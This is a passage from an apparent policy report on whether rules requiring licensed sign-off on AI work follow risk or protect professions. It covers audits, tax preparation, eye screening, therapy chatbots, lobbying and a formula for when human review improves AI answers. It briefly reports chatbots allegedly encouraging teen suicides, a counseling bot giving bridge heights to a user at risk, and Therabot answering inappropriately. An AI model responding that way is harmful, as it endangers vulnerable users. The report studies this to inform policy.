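An AI company could therefore analyze a retailer's whole ledger and sell the owner a list of suspected errors. But it couldn't use auditors' wording to assure the retailer's bank that the accounts are reliable, because the act reserves that wording for license holders. The act's commentary mentions a few states that let unlicensed people audit if they don't use the CPA title. Even in those states, a company listed on a US stock exchange couldn't use an unlicensed auditor's opinion, because it needs an audit by a firm registered with the federal audit regulator.

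The act and the Alabama Legislature's *HB59* both define an audit by reference to professional standards. The AICPA writes those standards for audits of private companies, and state boards adopt them, so a professional association helps define the work that only its members and other license holders may do. The American Medical Association has no comparable role in defining the practice of medicine.

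### Tax returns and Loving v. IRS

In 2011 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, tried to extend licensing to tax preparation. After finding problems among paid preparers, it issued rules requiring them to pass an exam, pay annual fees and take 15 hours of courses a year. It expected the rules to cover 600,000 to 700,000 people. Three independent preparers sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in 2014.

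The IRS relied on an 1884 statute that lets it regulate "representatives" who practice before the Treasury Department. Writing for the court in *Sabina Loving, et al v. IRS, et al*, Kavanaugh (2014) said that a preparer assists a taxpayer but doesn't represent one. Preparers can't bind their clients, who ordinarily must still sign their own returns. Filing a return also isn't "practice" before the agency, since there is no dispute to argue at that stage. Congress had also passed specific penalties for preparers, which would have been pointless if the IRS already had such broad power.

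The court decided what the statute allowed, not whether licensing preparers was a good idea. Former IRS commissioners and the National Consumer Law Center had supported the agency, so competitors weren't the only ones who wanted preparers to be licensed.

Tax software asks the user questions, fills in a form and leaves the user to sign it, without review by a licensed professional. Quicken Family Lawyer did much the same for wills and leases, and a judge briefly barred it in Texas. The difference in treatment is hard to explain by risk alone, because a wrong tax return can also be expensive. But the IRS can compare a return with reports from employers and banks, while nobody routinely checks a will. These checks protect the taxpayer less when the software misses a deduction that no employer or bank reports.

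CPAs who prepare tax returns still answer to their state board, even though they don't need a license for that work. If a CPA and an unlicensed preparer both file careless returns written by AI, the board can discipline only the CPA.

### Signing other people's work

An audit team first decides where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. It then gathers evidence, such as invoices and bank confirmations, and records its work in the audit file. Senior staff review the file. The engagement partner, who has overall responsibility for the audit, decides whether the evidence supports the opinion.

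On a large audit, the partner who signs cannot recheck every invoice. The signature already covers work by dozens of junior staff, and the partner relies on their supervisors, the audit file and the firm's quality controls. An AI tool fits into this arrangement more easily than into one where a physician must personally assess each patient.

US firms have so far treated AI output much like a junior's work. In 2024, some told the audit regulator's staff that employees who use generative AI are still responsible for the results, and that supervisors should review the work as diligently as before (CPA Practice Advisor, *How Auditors Are Currently Using Generative AI*, 2024). In October 2026, the AICPA published a practice aid that gives the engagement partner more specific duties. According to *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026), partners should understand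 the AI tools their teams use, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure staff use them properly.

The comparison with junior staff has a weakness, because a careless junior affects a few audits, while a firm may use the same faulty tool on hundreds of clients. Each partner would see only a few of the errors and might not recognize a pattern. The firm therefore has to provide much of the protection by testing the tool before any partner signs.

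State boards can also check the signers. The model act lets a board review license holders' publicly available work at random, without waiting for a complaint, and requires audit firms to undergo peer review by outside CPAs. A board could use its random reviews to look for careless use of AI.

### Testing every transaction

Auditors have traditionally tested a sample of transactions because testing them all took too long. Software can now examine every one, and some firms test all of a company's journal entries (the records in its ledger), according to the law firm King & Spalding.

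Suppose a company has a million invoices, of which 1,000 are wrong. An auditor who checks 60 at random has a 94 percent chance of finding no errors. If an AI tool flags 90 percent of the wrong invoices and 1 percent of the correct ones, it produces about 10,900 flags, of which roughly eleven in twelve are false alarms. Investigating them all at five minutes each would take more than 900 hours, compared with five hours for the original sample, so the auditor's work shifts from choosing invoices to deciding which flags matter.

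Auditors must get reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning one large enough to affect investors' decisions. They don't have to find every error, so they can start with the largest invoices. They can also check a random sample of 200 flags. This would take about 17 hours, turn up about 17 errors and let them estimate roughly how many errors the remaining flags contain. But a firm under pressure to finish could make the tool less sensitive until the number of flags fits the budget.

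Full testing also covers only what the company recorded. A fake sale can have a matching fake invoice, and a hidden debt isn't in the ledger. Auditors still need evidence from outside the company, however good the software is.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of US-listed companies and inspects the firms that do them, amended two of its standards in June 2024 to deal with these problems (PCAOB, 2024). *Chair Williams Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities* warns that auditors may miss misstatements if they don't properly investigate items the software identifies. They may also trust electronic information that came from a third party but passed through the company, which could have altered it.

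Williams also worried about auditors avoiding useful software because they were unsure whether the standards allowed it. The amendments were meant to encourage the use of technology as well as control it. They apply in full to audits of calendar year 2026, according to CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*, so auditors have little experience of how well they work.

The amendments concern data analysis in general, and the PCAOB has not yet written a standard specifically for generative AI. Accounting Today's *PCAOB explores generative AI* reported that the firms PCAOB staff asked in 2024 were using it mainly for research and administrative work, such as first drafts of memos. Those findings are now more than two years old and are weak evidence of current use. In 2026 the board asked for public comment on how to update its standards for AI, and its chief auditor's office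 is setting up a process for firms to ask about novel uses.

The board's leaders have differed more in emphasis than in substance. In December 2025, George Botic, then acting chair, warned that too much reliance on AI could "threaten auditors' professional skepticism and judgment" (CFO Brew, *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB*, 2025). Jim Logothetis, the current chair, thinks AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, *PCAOB's Logothetis*, 2026). Logothetis is a former partner at EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, where he spent 40 years (Bramwell, *Retired EY Partner Tapped to Lead PCAOB*, 2026). That experience is useful for judging audit tools, but his former firm has a stake in the rules the board writes.

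### Nobody measures whether audits improve

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, has also encouraged the use of AI. It said when it published its first AI guidance in June 2025 that AI tools "have significant potential to enhance audit quality" (FRC, 2025).

On the same day, the FRC published its *Thematic Review* (2025) of how the six largest UK firms approve automated tools for use in audits. It found that none of them formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. Some also lacked performance indicators for the tools, according to caalley's *Big accounting firms fail to track AI impact on audit quality* (2025). The firms may have tested whether the software works as designed, but such tests wouldn't show whether auditors who use it find more misstatements.

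Audit quality is hard to measure because nobody knows how many misstatements an audit missed. A firm could still run old audits through a new tool and check whether the tool finds errors that came to light later. It could also plant errors in test data and compare teams with and without the tool. A partner would learn more from either test than from a record that the firm had approved the software.

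The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) focuses on records. The file for each audit must document the AI tools the team used, but the firm can keep some of the technical detail centrally so that teams don't have to repeat it in every file. An inspector who wants to know whether a tool was suitable therefore has to examine the firm as well as the individual audit.

In 2026 the FRC added guidance on generative AI and on AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own. Its examples include summarizing board minutes and reviewing contracts to check when a company should record revenue. Firms can decide how much checking each use needs, but "ultimate responsibility always rests with the human auditor", according to ICAS's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*. The guidance doesn't require a person to repeat the AI's work.

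In 2023, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants revised its code, which many countries adopt or adapt, to address technology. Accountants must judge whether a system's output is suitable for their purpose before using it. To protect auditors' independence, the revisions also make clear that the code's limits on providing other services to audit clients can apply when a firm sells or licenses software to a company it audits. Otherwise, a firm could supply the AI that prepares a company's accounts and then audit those accounts.

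Auditor independence is becoming a larger issue as firms build and buy more AI. Umesh (2026) reports in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* that the FRC published guidance on the issue in November 2026. The AICPA is also considering how technology affects its independence rules. Cohn (2026) reports in *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* that Christina Ho, a former PCAOB member who now works at Oath Verified, thinks the AICPA should hear more from technology companies.

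### The fifth year of college

The rules on who may become a CPA provide some of the best evidence that tighter licensing can fail to improve quality. States raised the college requirement from 120 credit hours to 150 at different times, in effect adding a fifth year. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios 2022) used those different dates to compare accountants who qualified under the two rules.

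The number of people taking the CPA exam for the first time fell by 15 percent after a new rule required an extra year of college, according to American Experiment's *Study finds increasing licensing requirements does not improve the quality of services*. The rule discouraged strong candidates as well as weak ones. Barrios found no difference in labor market measures of quality, and accountants who qualified under the rule left public accounting at about the same rate as other accountants and wrote about as well. These measures don't directly show whether audits improved, but the extra year should have had some visible effect if it mattered much.

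The cost also fell unevenly. *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (Sutherland, 2023) reported that entry declined 13 percent more among minority candidates than among others. Its evidence on parental income and financial aid suggests that the expense was one reason.

In 2025, the AICPA and NASBA changed their model act to let people qualify with a bachelor's degree, two years of experience and the exam, while keeping the routes that require more education and one year of experience. At least half the states have been creating alternatives to the 150-hour rule, according to Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants*.

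The profession would not have made this change if it only wanted to keep newcomers out. The joint committee that drafted the change wanted to maintain a "strong pipeline of accounting talent", and accounting firms make money from the people they hire. An accountant who works alone gains less from a larger supply of graduates and may lose business to them.

### Why accountants have fought less over AI

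One explanation for the quiet is that accounting firms own or license the AI and keep much of what it saves. If so, they would object less to AI than to rules about who gets the savings, as the AICPA has done. In June 2026 an IRS office issued guidelines suggesting that tax practitioners who use generative AI pass the savings on to clients. The AICPA objected that the guidelines didn't seem to allow value-based fees and overlooked the costs and risks of adopting AI, according to WICPA's *AICPA seeks IRS clarity on AI guidelines, CPA fees* (2026). The American Bar Association, by contrast, had already told lawyers who bill by the hour that they can't charge for hours AI saved.

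But partners in law firms also own their businesses and profit from AI. The public disputes over AI in law are mostly about companies such as OpenAI that offer help directly to people without lawyers. Ownership can explain why accountants welcome AI in their own offices, but not why they haven't tried to stop outsiders from selling it.

The other explanation is that the law reserves the signing of audits for licensed accountants and leaves most accounting work open to anyone. State boards can't treat a bookkeeping or tax program as unauthorized practice merely because it does that open work. The law clearly bars an AI company from issuing audit opinions, so there is less to argue about than when a chatbot gives something close to legal advice.

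If this explanation is right, accountants would be expected to fight threats to their control of the signature, as they have over private equity. The model act requires CPAs to own a majority of an audit firm, so investors buy the consulting and tax business and leave a separate CPA-owned firm to sign audits. NASBA (2026) reported that when the AICPA's ethics committee proposed new independence rules for these arrangements, it received 81 comment letters, more than a third of them from NASBA and state boards. Commenters argued that the draft was too complex and did too little about the appearance of independence, and the committee rewrote it.

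The same NASBA newsletter covers AI only in items on research grants and a chatbot for exam candidates. The two grants for AI research total $20,885. The SEC, the federal securities regulator, had received six comment letters, generally supportive, when it considered the PCAOB's technology amendments. That count understates the interest, because the PCAOB had already held its own consultation. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that dozens of letters to the PCAOB in 2026 put AI and private equity at the top of its agenda. People in the field are worried about AI, mainly about how auditors use it.

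The AICPA also lobbies for more independent checks. It and California's CPA society asked the state to raise the minimum level of assurance for companies' greenhouse gas data, the Journal of Accountancy reported. Better checks could help investors and would also bring business to accountants.

The second explanation therefore fits the evidence better, although both probably contribute. The argument for AI is also weaker in accountancy than in medicine or law, because few individuals ever need an audit, while millions of Americans can't find a doctor or afford a lawyer.

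An AI company could still enter the market as private equity did, by owning the software and employing most of the staff while a small CPA firm signs the audit opinions. The independence rules now under revision could determine which companies that firm may audit. State boards have also expressed broad support for a common definition of public accountancy in the next edition of the model act. If that definition reserved more than attest and compilation work for licensees, boards could face disputes over AI bookkeeping and tax advice like those bar regulators already face over legal chatbots.

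## Do the rules follow risk or professional boundaries?

Accountants have fought hard over who signs audits but hardly at all over who uses AI for bookkeeping. This suggests that disputes over AI arise around the work reserved for a profession, which isn't always the riskiest work. Rules meant to protect the public should be strictest where the risk is greatest, while rules meant to protect incumbents should be strictest around reserved work, so the wording of the rules offers a partial test of the two explanations.

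### What each explanation predicts

If legislators and licensing bodies write the rules to keep people safe, the strictest ones should apply where a mistake does the most harm and is hardest to undo. A rule that relies on a reviewer should specify what the reviewer must do, since signing off on work doesn't by itself catch mistakes. Good enough results, such as a low error rate over thousands of cases, should also be grounds for relaxing the rule.

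If incumbents shape the rules to protect their income, strictness would change at the boundary of the work reserved for licensed professionals, even where the risk is the same on both sides. The rules would specify who must sign off on the AI's work but not how they must review it, because a quick signature can earn the same fee as a careful one. No evidence about the AI would be enough to relax the rules, because a better system would compete more strongly with the incumbents.

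These predictions are often the same. States reserved surgery for surgeons because it is dangerous, so a rule that follows the legal boundary of surgery also follows risk. The most useful rules for telling the predictions apart cover safe work that a profession has reserved or dangerous work that anyone may do.

### Ten rules

The table applies the test to ten rules. One is Delaware's ban on AI holding medical licenses or using titles such as physician or nurse, described in *Doctor Who?*, a newsletter from the digital health investor Rock Health.

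| Rule | Stricter where harm is greater? | Specifies the review? | Can evidence relax it? | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona: insurers' refusals of care | Yes | Partly | No | A doctor must judge each refusal, which could leave a patient untreated, but not each approval |
| Texas: medical records made with AI | No | Partly | No | A note about a sore throat needs the same review as one about chemotherapy |
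| Illinois: AI therapy | Partly | No | No | Bad therapy can do serious harm, but the act exempts physicians who provide it |
| South Carolina: online eye tests | No | Partly | No | The law covers low-risk renewals too, and FDA clearance makes no difference |
| Utah: Doctronic's renewals | Yes | Partly | Yes | The agreement excludes controlled substances and reduces review in stages |
| Delaware: AI licenses and titles | No | No | No | The bar applies whatever the system does and however well it does it |
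| American Bar Association opinion: lawyers' use of AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lawyers should check court filings fully, but testing a tool can justify reading fewer contracts |
| Georgia: legal advice by nonlawyers | No | No | No | Correct advice about a parking ticket is as illegal as wrong advice about an eviction |
| England: Garfield's debt claims | Yes | Partly | Partly | The regulator barred the riskiest function and left the firm room to move to sampled review |
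| Model accountancy act: audit opinions | Partly | Yes | No | Outsiders rely on audits and standards define the work, but no test result lets a non-CPA sign |

Seven of the ten rules have no provision for loosening in response to evidence. This fits the incumbent explanation, but it may mostly reflect what kind of document each rule is. All seven are laws or, for accountants, a model law, while the other three are an agreement, an ethics opinion and a regulator's authorization. Whatever their motives, legislatures seldom write laws that loosen automatically as test results arrive. A legislature can instead let an agency grant exceptions, as Utah's did.

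The difference between the two American rules on legal work is harder to explain by risk. The bar association's opinion lets lawyers adjust their checking to the tool and the task, while Georgia's ban gives no one else that flexibility, even if they use the same software for the same client. Hundreds of lawyers have filed invented citations, which weakens the argument that lawyers should have this discretion because they are trained to use it well and can lose their licenses if they don't.

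Several of the codings are disputable. Arizona's law gets a "yes" for following harm, but refusals also cost physicians income, so the law fits both explanations. Utah's agreement gets a "yes" for evidence even though it sets no pass mark, so officials could relax the review on weak results. Someone who worries more about undetected glaucoma would change South Carolina's first "no" to "partly". The audit rule could be coded either way, because a small charity's audit needs a CPA's signature just as a bank's does. The ten rules also aren't a random sample, so the reasons for each coding matter more than the totals.

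The column on specifying the review has a different weakness, because it treats vague wording as a sign that a profession wanted easy fees when others can benefit from that wording too. Many state bills on insurers require a human to sign off on AI decisions without specifying how thorough the review must be, according to PYMNTS's *States, Feds Clash Over Limiting Health Insurers' Use of AI* (2026). Insurers pay these reviewers and benefit if the reviews are quick, so the vagueness may reflect the insurers' influence more than the physicians'.

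### Eye screening without a physician

In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first autonomous system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, as Carrington Coleman's *Wade's Health Law Highlights for October 14, 2025* (2025) notes. Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices. A staff member in a primary care clinic photographs the patient's eyes. Without a physician having to look at the photographs, the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the test in a year.

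The company's founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, and colleagues tested the software in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (2018). They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics and compared the software's results with an expert center's readings of more detailed images. Of the 198 people who had more than mild disease and a complete set of results, the software detected 173, or 87 percent. It correctly cleared about 90 percent of those with mild disease or none. The researchers had set in advance a minimum of 85 percent for the first figure and 82.5 percent for the second.

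The software therefore missed about one in eight people who needed a specialist. The FDA noted that about half of Americans with diabetes don't see an eye doctor each year, which makes the misses less alarming than they would be if everyone otherwise got an expert examination. The disease also usually progresses slowly, so a second test a year later can often catch what the first one missed. The authorization fits the safety explanation well because the task was narrow, the company had tested the software against a fixed standard, and many patients would probably not have been tested otherwise.

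The panel that the AMA convenes to write billing codes created a code for autonomous AI eye screening, which took effect in 2021. The AMA would not have let clinics bill for the screening if it only wanted to keep AI out, but few physicians stood to lose from it. Primary care clinics gained a service they could sell, and eye specialists gained referrals. In a trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024), 164 young people with diabetes either got the AI test at a clinic visit or received a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye exam, compared with 22 percent of the referral group. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64 percent then saw a specialist.

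Radiologists reacted differently to AI that might do their own work. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that autonomous AI wasn't ready for use in radiology. The difference fits a narrower version of the incumbent explanation, in which professions accept AI that brings them patients and resist AI that replaces them. It also fits the safety explanation, because a chest scan can show dozens of conditions, while the eye software checks for only one.

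The AMA is now trying to create codes for more autonomous AI, under the name "clinically meaningful algorithmic analyses". According to *The ChatGPT, health tech vendor reckoning* in Becker's ASC Review, nurse leaders have objected that registered nurses still have no standalone billing code. The AMA earns money by licensing the code set, so it has an interest in codes that people use.

Permission and payment didn't lead to wide use of AI eye screening, at least at first. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Kevin Wu and colleagues counted 15,097 claims under the billing code by June 2023. About 38 million Americans have diabetes, so these claims cover at most about one in 2,500 of them. The database doesn't include every patient, and the count is more than three years old. Still, as with Sedasys, the rules were only one obstacle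 to adoption.

### The therapy ban and the Therabot trial

Illinois banned AI therapy about four months after the best evidence in favor of such therapy appeared. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had developed. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list.

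Symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among Therabot users with depression and 31 percent among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19 percent in the eating disorder group. All three groups improved more than the people on the waiting list. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist.

The trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, because nobody in the comparison group saw one as part of the study. Comparison with a waiting list also tends to make a treatment look better, since people who know they are getting nothing may feel worse or put off helping themselves. Staff also read Therabot's messages after it sent them, and intervened 15 times because a participant might be in danger and 13 times because Therabot had answered inappropriately, for example by giving medical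 advice. At that rate, a service with a million users would need about 260,000 interventions. Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health.

This is a good argument for requiring supervision, but Illinois also bans supervised chatbots, even if staff read every message. If safety were the only aim, legislators could have allowed chatbots that had passed a trial, with the same monitoring. Vermont comes closer to this by letting professionals prescribe software that qualifies as a medical device.

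Legislators did have evidence of harm. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In August 2025, weeks after Illinois legislators passed the act, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) showed that products sold for counseling could fail too. When a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York, one bot expressed sympathy and gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers.

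Lawsuits can't show how often chatbots do harm, because people in crisis are also among those most likely to turn to them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Some of them will die by suicide even if the chatbot always responds well, and others may be alive because of conversations that will never come up in court.

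The two deaths involved companion or general-purpose chatbots. Illinois' act exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to offer therapy, so the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that the ban doesn't apply. A company that tests a chatbot for treating depression and advertises it accurately can't argue this. The act is therefore strictest with the products most likely to have been tested in a trial. This is a poor way to reduce harm, but it could as easily result from regulating by the word "therapy" as from wanting to protect therapists.

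The AMA has asked Congress to address chatbots more directly. In a letter quoted in the AMA's *Top stories of Advocacy Update* (2026), it acknowledged that AI tools may expand access to mental health care but warned of "emotional dependency, misinformation, and inadequate crisis response". Safeguards against those dangers could apply to any chatbot, whatever its maker calls it. Others want to define the evidence a product would need. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) describes a workshop that used mental health chatbots and autonomous prescribing for high blood pressure as examples. The participants included developers and investment firms, who would profit from a clear route to market.

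### Chatbots that nobody signs for

When OpenAI launched a health feature for ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people a week were asking the chatbot about health and wellness. No licensed person approves those answers, or what ChatGPT tells people about their evictions, divorces and debts.

Neither risk nor incumbents' interests explains this. Rules based on risk would subject an activity with this many users to at least some of the checks that Texas requires for a note about a sore throat. If the rules served incumbents, physicians and lawyers would have used them to stop their largest new competitor first.

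Licensing bodies' enforcement powers explain more, since a medical board can discipline physicians but may have no power over a software company. *AMA calls for regulatory crackdown on chatbots, wellness AI* (Aguilar, 2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI released a free version of ChatGPT that only clinicians can use. A board can discipline a physician who relies on a wrong answer from that version, but it has nobody to discipline if a patient gets the same answer from ChatGPT at home.

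Federal device law leaves a similar gap, because whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A company can say its chatbot isn't for medical use while millions of people use it that way. Aguilar reported that the AMA wants to close this gap. Doing so would extend the rules to chatbots that people use for medical purposes, as the safety explanation predicts, and it would also burden a free competitor to the doctor's office.

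It is unclear whether the lack of sign-off does more harm than good. In the experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues, people who consulted chatbots identified medical conditions no better than people who used other sources, so the benefit may be smaller than one would expect from the number of users. But requiring sign-off would in practice shut the service down. If each of the 230 million people asked one question a week and a physician spent three minutes on each answer, the work would take about 290,000 full-time physicians, more than a quarter of those in the United States.

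### Who spends on each side

The AMA spent $8 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, compared with a quarterly average of $4.77 million since 2008, according to Legis1. Little of that spending may have concerned AI. The AMA's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 has more than 200 entries, on subjects including vaccines, visas for foreign doctors and fuel economy standards. About one in twenty mentions AI or chatbots, on topics including payment for AI services, AI in prior authorization and guardrails for mental health chatbots.

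OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Health-care organizations, by contrast, spent less in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Emerson's *Healthcare's top lobbying spenders in 2026 so far* (2026). But AI companies also lobby about chips, data centers and government contracts, and POGO notes that some of them favor more oversight. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) also counts lobbying on autonomous vehicles as AI lobbying. Such totals reflect the industry's overall interest in federal policy and provide little evidence about sign-off.

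AI companies and their executives have much more money in elections. Sludge (2026) reported that by February 2026 a political committee called Leading the Future claimed to have $125 million, much of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. At its early 2025 rate, the AMA would take almost four years to spend that much on federal lobbying. Committees funded by Meta and Anthropic planned to spend $65 million and $20 million respectively. The money isn't all on one side. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes it as a contest between competing visions within the industry.

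Companies that want to sell health-care AI also have allies in the federal government. Trump administration officials have backed Utah's renewal trial and plan to offer more than $50 million in research awards for conversational AI that can deliver heart care, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *AI, Tech Leaders Are Lobbying Trump Health Officials* (Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir, 2026) reports that industry insiders and officials have also worked together in a government-run Slack workspace on a campaign to get Americans to manage their care and medical records through apps. Patients' groups have no comparable budget, though wealthy supporters back some of the positions they favor.

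Federal figures leave out much of the fight over sign-off, because states write most licensing rules. In the states, physicians' network of medical societies may matter more than a larger budget in Washington. Incumbents also disagree with one another. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two of Utah's largest health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's AI trials. PYMNTS reported that insurers' trade group wants a "consistent, national approach" instead of the state limits that physicians support, even though insurers employ the doctors who review claims.

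We can also learn more from the AMA's requests than from its budget. According to *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), the AMA wants physicians to lead any use of AI in health care, and in November it began lobbying for laws to protect them from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient. Together, these would let physicians keep control of the work while being less liable when it goes wrong. But the AMA has also called for the FDA to regulate generative AI according to risk, as an organization concerned with safety would.

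### Why a selfish rule can still be a good one

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how mixed motives produce lasting rules. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supplied the public argument, and politicians could please both groups with one vote. Illinois' ban on AI therapy drew similar support from people worried about vulnerable users and from therapists who stood to keep clients. Whether the ban reduces suicides depends on what those users do instead, not on how it affects therapists' income.

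People's motives affect how much to trust the evidence they present. Optometrists had good reason to look for faults in Visibly's eye test but no reason to publicize its successes, so their complaint was a poor guide to the test's overall value, even though they were right about the missing FDA clearance. The data should come from someone who gains nothing from the answer.

Knowing why a profession supports a rule also helps predict how the rule will change. A profession concerned with safety should accept a weaker rule once the AI proves safe, but one protecting its income will find a new objection. Physicians' associations could show which motive they have by committing now to an AI error rate at which they would accept less review.

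## Does a licensed reviewer make the AI's answer better?

Physicians would need to know how often they correct an AI system's wrong answers, and how often they change its right answers to wrong ones, before they could name an error rate at which they would accept less review.

### The arithmetic

Call the AI's accuracy *a*, the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects *c*, and the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils *f*. Accuracy after review is then:

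*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The table shows roughly what happens to 1,000 answers when a hypothetical reviewer corrects 40 percent of the wrong ones and makes 5 percent of the right ones wrong.

| AI's accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 40 | 84% |
| 88.9% | 44 | 44 | 88.9% |
| 95% | 20 | 48 | 92% |
| 99% | 4 | 50 | 94% |

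A reviewer corrects some share *c* of the AI's wrong answers and makes some share *f* of its right answers wrong. Review doesn't change overall accuracy when the AI's own accuracy, *a*, equals *c*/(*c* + *f*). If *c* is about 40 percent and *f* is 5 percent, that happens when *a* is about 89 percent. If the AI is more accurate than that, the reviewer makes its answers worse on average. Even if the AI is perfect, reviewed answers can't be more than 95 percent accurate at these rates, because the reviewer makes 5 percent of the right answers wrong.

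This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and weighting them by harm can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the 95 percent accurate AI reads scans and its errors are missed cancers, while the reviewer's errors are unnecessary follow-up scans, each a tenth as harmful as a missed cancer. The reviewer catches 20 missed cancers, which prevents as much harm as 200 unnecessary scans would cause, and adds only 48 unnecessary scans. Patients are better off even though accuracy has fallen. Review can also raise accuracy but increase total harm. When the AI is 80 percent accurate, the reviewer corrects 80 answers and spoils 40, but if each spoiled answer does three times as much harm as a corrected one would have done, review causes more harm than it prevents.

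The rates also change with circumstances. A better AI's remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower *c*. A reviewer who approves everything has a *c* and an *f* of zero, so their signature does not make the answers more accurate.

### What physicians do to an AI's draft

The most direct test of sign-off is a Google study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), in which actors played patients in 60 scenarios. An AI system interviewed them by text and drafted a medical note with possible diagnoses, a plan and a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician then edited the draft and decided whether to send the message. Other physicians compared the diagnoses before and after editing. The edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13.

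The same actors also saw early-career physicians, and nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who worked under the same rules. The supervisors improved these clinicians' diagnoses more often than the AI's, in 12 of the 60 cases from the physicians and 10 from the other clinicians. The AI's drafts were better before review, with the correct leading diagnosis in 82 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for the early-career physicians and 63 percent for the others. The formula predicts this pattern. Distrust of AI is unlikely to explain it, because the supervisors didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the draft.

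The supervisors' edits did less damage to the treatment plans than to the diagnoses, and they often added advice to seek more urgent care. One such edit could matter more than several slightly worse lists of diagnoses. The supervisors were also using an unfamiliar interface and couldn't examine anyone. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians. It still shows that an experienced physician who takes the time to edit can make a good draft worse.

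### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, lowers *c*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a summer 2025 experiment on whether training protects physicians from this bias. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

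Physicians who received sound AI advice scored 85 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained errors in half the cases scored 73 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If scores on the other half were unaffected, the gap on the flawed cases was about twice as large. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70 percent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

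Experience helps, but one experiment suggests that it doesn't help enough. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, when a suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent, and the least experienced readers' fell from 80 percent to 20 percent. The experiment dates from before 2025, and the AI was simulated and wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, far more often than a hospital should tolerate. But the task is close to sign-off, since an expert looked at the evidence, saw a proposed answer and had to accept or reject it.

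The bias toward deferring to an AI also grows as its answers become harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. These are the cases in which a client most needs the reviewer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had little confidence. Showing people the model's leading answers raised their accuracy by 17 points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, there was no significant gain, and people adopted the wrong answer more often than not. A rule that sends only the AI's doubtful cases to a human would therefore save time but wouldn't ensure that the human gets them right.

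### A physician with AI against AI alone

Researchers in medical informatics long assumed that a person working with a computer would outperform either one alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, points out that recent results contradict this.

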